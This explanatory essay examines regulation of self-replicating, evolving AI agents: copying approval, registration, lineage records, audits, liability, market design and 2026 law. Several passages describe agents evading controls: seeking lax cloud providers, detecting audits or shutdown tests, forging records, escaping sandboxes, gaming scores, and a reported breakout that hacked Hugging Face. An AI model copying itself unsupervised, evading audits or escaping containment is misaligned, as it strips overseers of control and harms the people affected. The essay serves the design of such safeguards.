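The simplest rule would stop an agent from starting another agent, or renting a server to run one, without a person's approval. Cloud providers, banks and suppliers of general models could enforce it by refusing to serve software without an approved account. The rule would hardly affect most businesses. For example, a broadband company could approve up to 500 copies of its complaints agent in advance, and would need to give new approval only if it wanted more.

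Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want stricter rules. They think central human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports their warning that an AI system that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive.

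Partial limits might still work for a while, but they could select for agents that evade them. Suppose each unregistered copy of an agent tries to start three more before somebody shuts it down. If cloud providers block 70% of the attempts, each copy starts an average of 0.9 new ones, and the line dies out after an average of ten copies, including the original. But if a variant seeks out careless providers and only 60% of its attempts fail, each copy starts an average of 1.2 new ones. After 20 rounds, one copy of that variant would have an average of about 38 running descendants.

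Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* reports that many Chinese experts consider fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can still impose computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. These controls work well on an agent that pays for its servers but do little against one that breaks into other people's. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves by exploiting security holes in other computers. Quotas also don't restrict people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

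A second kind of rule would require every running agent to have a responsible owner. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents digital identifiers and signed credentials. For example, a marketplace could certify that a seller's agent had completed its past sales, and a buyer's agent could check the signature before trading. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that broke the rules, or make it illegal to deal with unregistered ones.

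Small developers would have to spend time and money on registration, which could also expose customers' private affairs. Cryptography can reduce the loss of privacy, since an agent can prove that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its budget. It is harder to stop people from selling the use of their names. An owner might also have no idea what an agent is doing, so registering the owner's name makes it easier to impose a penalty but doesn't ensure that anyone supervises the agent.

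### Checks on what successors inherit

A vendor can review or discard prompts, memories and weights before reusing them. Müller and colleagues recommend treating modified versions of a model, such as fine-tuned models, merged models and adapters (small sets of weights added to an existing model), as genetic material. A vendor that found a harmful behaviour could then keep it out of the next version, even if that behaviour had attracted customers.

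Vendors could also remove some habits without first identifying them. If a freight company's software vendor returned a random 5% of its agents to an older, approved version every round, a habit would need an advantage of more than about 5.3% to keep spreading. The note-hoarding habit described earlier, with an advantage of about 4%, would slowly disappear. Unfortunately, useful habits with advantages that small would disappear too. The method also depends on the approved version being harmless.

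Reviewers can't read a change in a model's weights the way they can read a changed instruction. Replacing an agent may not remove a habit if the agent's notes remain, because its successor can pick up the habit from them.

### Rana and Singh's evolvability assessment

Rana and Singh, of the Indian Council of Medical Research, proposed in *PNAS* in July 2026 that developers add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing safety checks. It would check whether an agent, together with its memory, tools and surroundings, forms a working loop of copying, inheritance, variation and selection. They point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. Developers who tested only the original model would learn little about what the agent had become a month later.

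They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models and the reward models used in training. If somebody discovered a dangerous memory, the developer could use these records to find and recall every version that inherited it. They also propose conditions for release, most of which would block one route and leave others open.

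| Condition for release | What it would prevent | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous acquisition of cloud computing | An agent renting servers for its copies | Copying onto servers its owner already rents |
| No unsupervised self-deployment | An agent putting its own new version to work | A manager approving new versions without reading them |
| Signed variants that the developer can revoke | Continued use of a variant after its withdrawal | Use on machines that don't check signatures |
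| A restricted environment for running the agent | Access to outside systems | Escape through a security hole |
| Independent logs of high-risk actions | An agent altering the record of what it did | Harm through many actions that each look harmless |
| Shutdown tests, planned in advance, in unfamiliar conditions | Release of an agent that fails to shut down | An agent recognising the test |

Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but their conditions contain no numbers. One possible threshold is the number of rounds of selection between human reviews. If an agent's instructions change every night and one variant has a 10% advantage in each round, that variant grows from 1% of copies to about 2% in a week, 15% in a month and 98% in three months. A developer that reviewed the system weekly could remove the variant while it was rare, but by a quarterly review nearly every copy would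 have it.

### Audits and penalties

An agent that charges $100 to prepare a customs declaration might save $10 by not checking the product codes against the shipper's documents, and the shipper couldn't tell the difference. If audits catch 5% of skipped checks, the penalty has to exceed $200 for skipping to lose money on average. Refunding the shipper's $100 would cover half of that.

A $200 penalty might still let careless agents multiply faster. For example, a careful declaration might cost $80 to prepare and a careless one $70, with the owner spending all the revenue on running more copies. Each dollar spent on the careful agent would then bring in $1.25. The careless agent would keep an average of $90 per declaration after penalties, or about $1.29 for each dollar spent. If money or chips limit the number of copies, the penalty has to exceed $250 before the careful agent grows faster.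 If the number of customers is the limit, $200 is enough.

The penalty has to be much larger if the agent can detect audits and does its checks only when it expects one. An agent that recognises 80% of audits gets caught only 1% of the time, so the penalty has to exceed $1,000. If it recognises all of them, no penalty will deter it. The auditor can largely prevent this by choosing declarations at random after the agent has finished them, although the agent might then forge its records. Raising the penalty is a poor substitute, because heavy penalties can make evasion more attractive than honest work when auditors make mistakes.

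A customs authority, a trade association or a large shipper could run the audits. If each audit takes a person half an hour and costs $30, auditing one declaration in twenty adds an average of $1.50 per declaration. That is cheap, but skilled reviewers may be scarce. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, summarises an economics paper arguing that people's control over a machine-run economy will depend on how they allocate their capacity for monitoring and verification. Auditing a random sample uses much less of that capacity than approving every declaration.

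### Liability and payment for unpriced work

Liability gives a vendor a reason to be careful even without routine audits. If skipped checks cause an average of $25 of harm per declaration, the vendor does better by checking if it expects to pay for more than 40% of that harm. It may expect to pay less, because some victims never discover the cause and others can't prove it. A vendor with few assets can also go bankrupt instead of paying. Compulsory insurance would help, and it would give insurers a reason to inspect the agents.

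Blame is harder to assign when several agents contribute to a harm. Tomašev and colleagues say the cause could be hacking or a fault in the base model, the software around it, a user's request or the interaction between agents. They suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, as the law already treats a company. Victims could then claim compensation without proving which agent made the mistake. But a group of agents has no assets of its own, so the law would still have to specify who pays, and a temporary group might no longer exist when a victim files a claim.

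Some useful work, such as the pharmacy agents' tracking of medicine shortages, earns nothing because its benefits go to everyone. A government could pay for this work directly with taxpayers' money, but it would still need audits. If a customs authority pays a $12 bonus for each fully checked declaration, an honest agent gains $2 by checking. But an agent that skips the checks and claims the bonus anyway gains $10 more than the honest one, so the penalty for a false claim has to exceed $200, as before.

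### Markets designed for agents

Tomašev and colleagues would also design some of the markets in which agents compete. One proposal adapts the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of a fair auction. Every user gets the same amount of a special currency, and the users' agents bid for shared resources such as computing power, data and early places in the queue. A florist who needs an hour of computing tonight can bid high for it, while a historian can spend the same budget on ten cheaper hours later in the month. The auction succeeds if neither would rather have the other's purchases and leftover currency.

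The auction is meant to be fair, but it would also weaken selection. If everybody receives the same budget every month, an agent that wins this month can't use its winnings to buy more computing power next month. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid better, and that the auction leaves out people who don't use agents. Anyone who could register under ten names would get ten budgets, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human being, such as an iris scan or confirmation from other verified people.

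Controlled separation from the human economy would limit growth more directly. In the earlier example, a copy that costs $1 to run earns $1.20. If agents earned a special currency and could convert only 80% of it into computing power, the number of copies would shrink by 4% a period instead of growing by 20%. The limit would hold back useful agents as much as harmful ones, and it would favour owners who can pay for extra copies from other income. It would also fail if a single large exchange ignored it.

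A third design, the "mission economy", would reward agents for progress towards a public goal. Critics of such programmes for human organisations say they tend to favour particular companies or solutions and overlook side effects. Agents might also raise their score without achieving the goal. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with supervised trials, such as managing a university campus's electricity or sharing irrigation water in one farming district.

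They expect these markets to move too fast for people to watch every transaction. AI monitors would flag suspicious activity, other automated systems would freeze accounts and gather evidence, and human experts would decide only the hardest cases. This keeps costs down, but people would see only what the monitors flagged, and monitors built on the same model as the traders could miss the same things the traders miss.

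### Easier switching

Competition authorities could require vendors to let customers take their records with them when they switch. This would make the note-hoarding freight agent much less profitable, because a broker could replace it without losing the agent's notes on customers. Tomašev and colleagues give a similar reason for open standards that let agents from different vendors work together. Without such standards, each platform could become a "walled garden" that users can't easily leave.

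Easier switching can also help bad agents spread faster. Suppose a customs agent that skips checks can charge $90 instead of $100. If changing agents costs a shipper the equivalent of $15 per declaration, no shipper will switch to save $10. If a rule making records portable cuts that cost to $3, shippers will switch, and careful vendors will have to drop their checks or lose business. The same rule protects shippers from an agent that overcharges by $5. It improves what buyers can see, such as price, but worsens hidden qualities such as how carefully an agent checks declarations. Accuracy collapsed in a similar way in the experimental market where customers paid for wrong answers.

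Authorities can avoid this by introducing audits before they make switching easier. Vendors could instead agree to keep the checks, but an agreement between competitors about quality might break competition law. They wouldn't need such an agreement if a regulator set the same minimum standard for everyone.

### What the law required in late 2026

By late 2026, the main legal frameworks treated AI agents as products and services, with little attention to how they might evolve. Rana and Singh observe that frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework focus on intended use, capability, oversight and monitoring after release. These checks don't detect when a product has become a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection.

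The AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The Act's timetable applied this duty from August 2026. The Act also provides for a database of high-risk systems, but an entry covers a system, not each running copy. A California law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Neither law gives an agent an identifier that leads back to its owner.

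China has made more detailed plans for such identifiers. Three government bodies issued guidelines for agents on 8 May, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines, as translated by Geopolitechs, call on authorities to "explore" registration platforms with digital identities and to ensure that users keep the final say over what agents decide. In sensitive industries, regulators are to decide which uses are permitted and apply measures such as filing requirements, testing and recalls.

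*《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* describes eight Chinese national documents on connecting agents, which cover identity codes and identity management. They are technical guidance and don't create a legal duty to register. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* records further guidance, issued in July, for organisations that deploy or use agents. China was still working on broader legislation, and China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the State Council's plan for 2026 called for faster progress on it.

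China also has binding rules on AI that imitates human interaction, which took effect in July 2026, according to the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* summarises the draft, which required providers to tell users they were dealing with AI and to alert them after two hours of continuous use. Such an alert would slightly reduce the advantage a companion app gains by keeping people talking.

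Liability depends heavily on the kind of harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for a purely financial loss such as an inflated freight bill. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In the US, liability rests mostly on state law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that it acted autonomously.

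The law regulates replication much less. The AI Act's preamble lists models that copy themselves among possible systemic risks, and the Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce such risks. California requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, which include a model evading its developer's or user's control. Illinois's governor signed an AI Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Neither the AI Act nor the Californian law requires an owner to get approval for each new copy of an agent, or to keep the lineage records that Rana and Singh propose.

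### The costs of precaution

Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle to argue that regulators should act immediately. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, the principle means that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues go further and argue that society should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

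Boudry objects that this leaves out the harm of delaying a useful technology. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. An AI rule could do similar damage if it kept a good diagnostic agent out of hospitals for years.

The Rio wording partly addresses the objection, because it requires measures to be worth their cost. If a rule costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, it is worth its cost when the chance without the rule is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Nobody knows the chance, but cheap rules need much less evidence than expensive ones. Requiring approval for unsupervised copying looks cheap, whereas reviewing every change to every agent would be very expensive. Boudry supports a ban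 on releasing self-replicating agents, despite his doubts about the principle.

He also argues that nobody could predict exactly which escaped AI systems would cause trouble. This is a reason to control copying first, since limiting copying doesn't require that prediction. Commenters on his essay point to an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The incident shows that owners can't take containment for granted, though it doesn't show that the agents evolved.

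Acting early is also easier because companies can still stop most agents by closing an account. Once agents have spread to computers that no responsible owner controls, people would have to find every copy to stop them. For comparison, Quillette notes that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. A plateau would also make early rules less burdensome for vendors, because a product held back three months for approval would be less likely to be obsolete by then.
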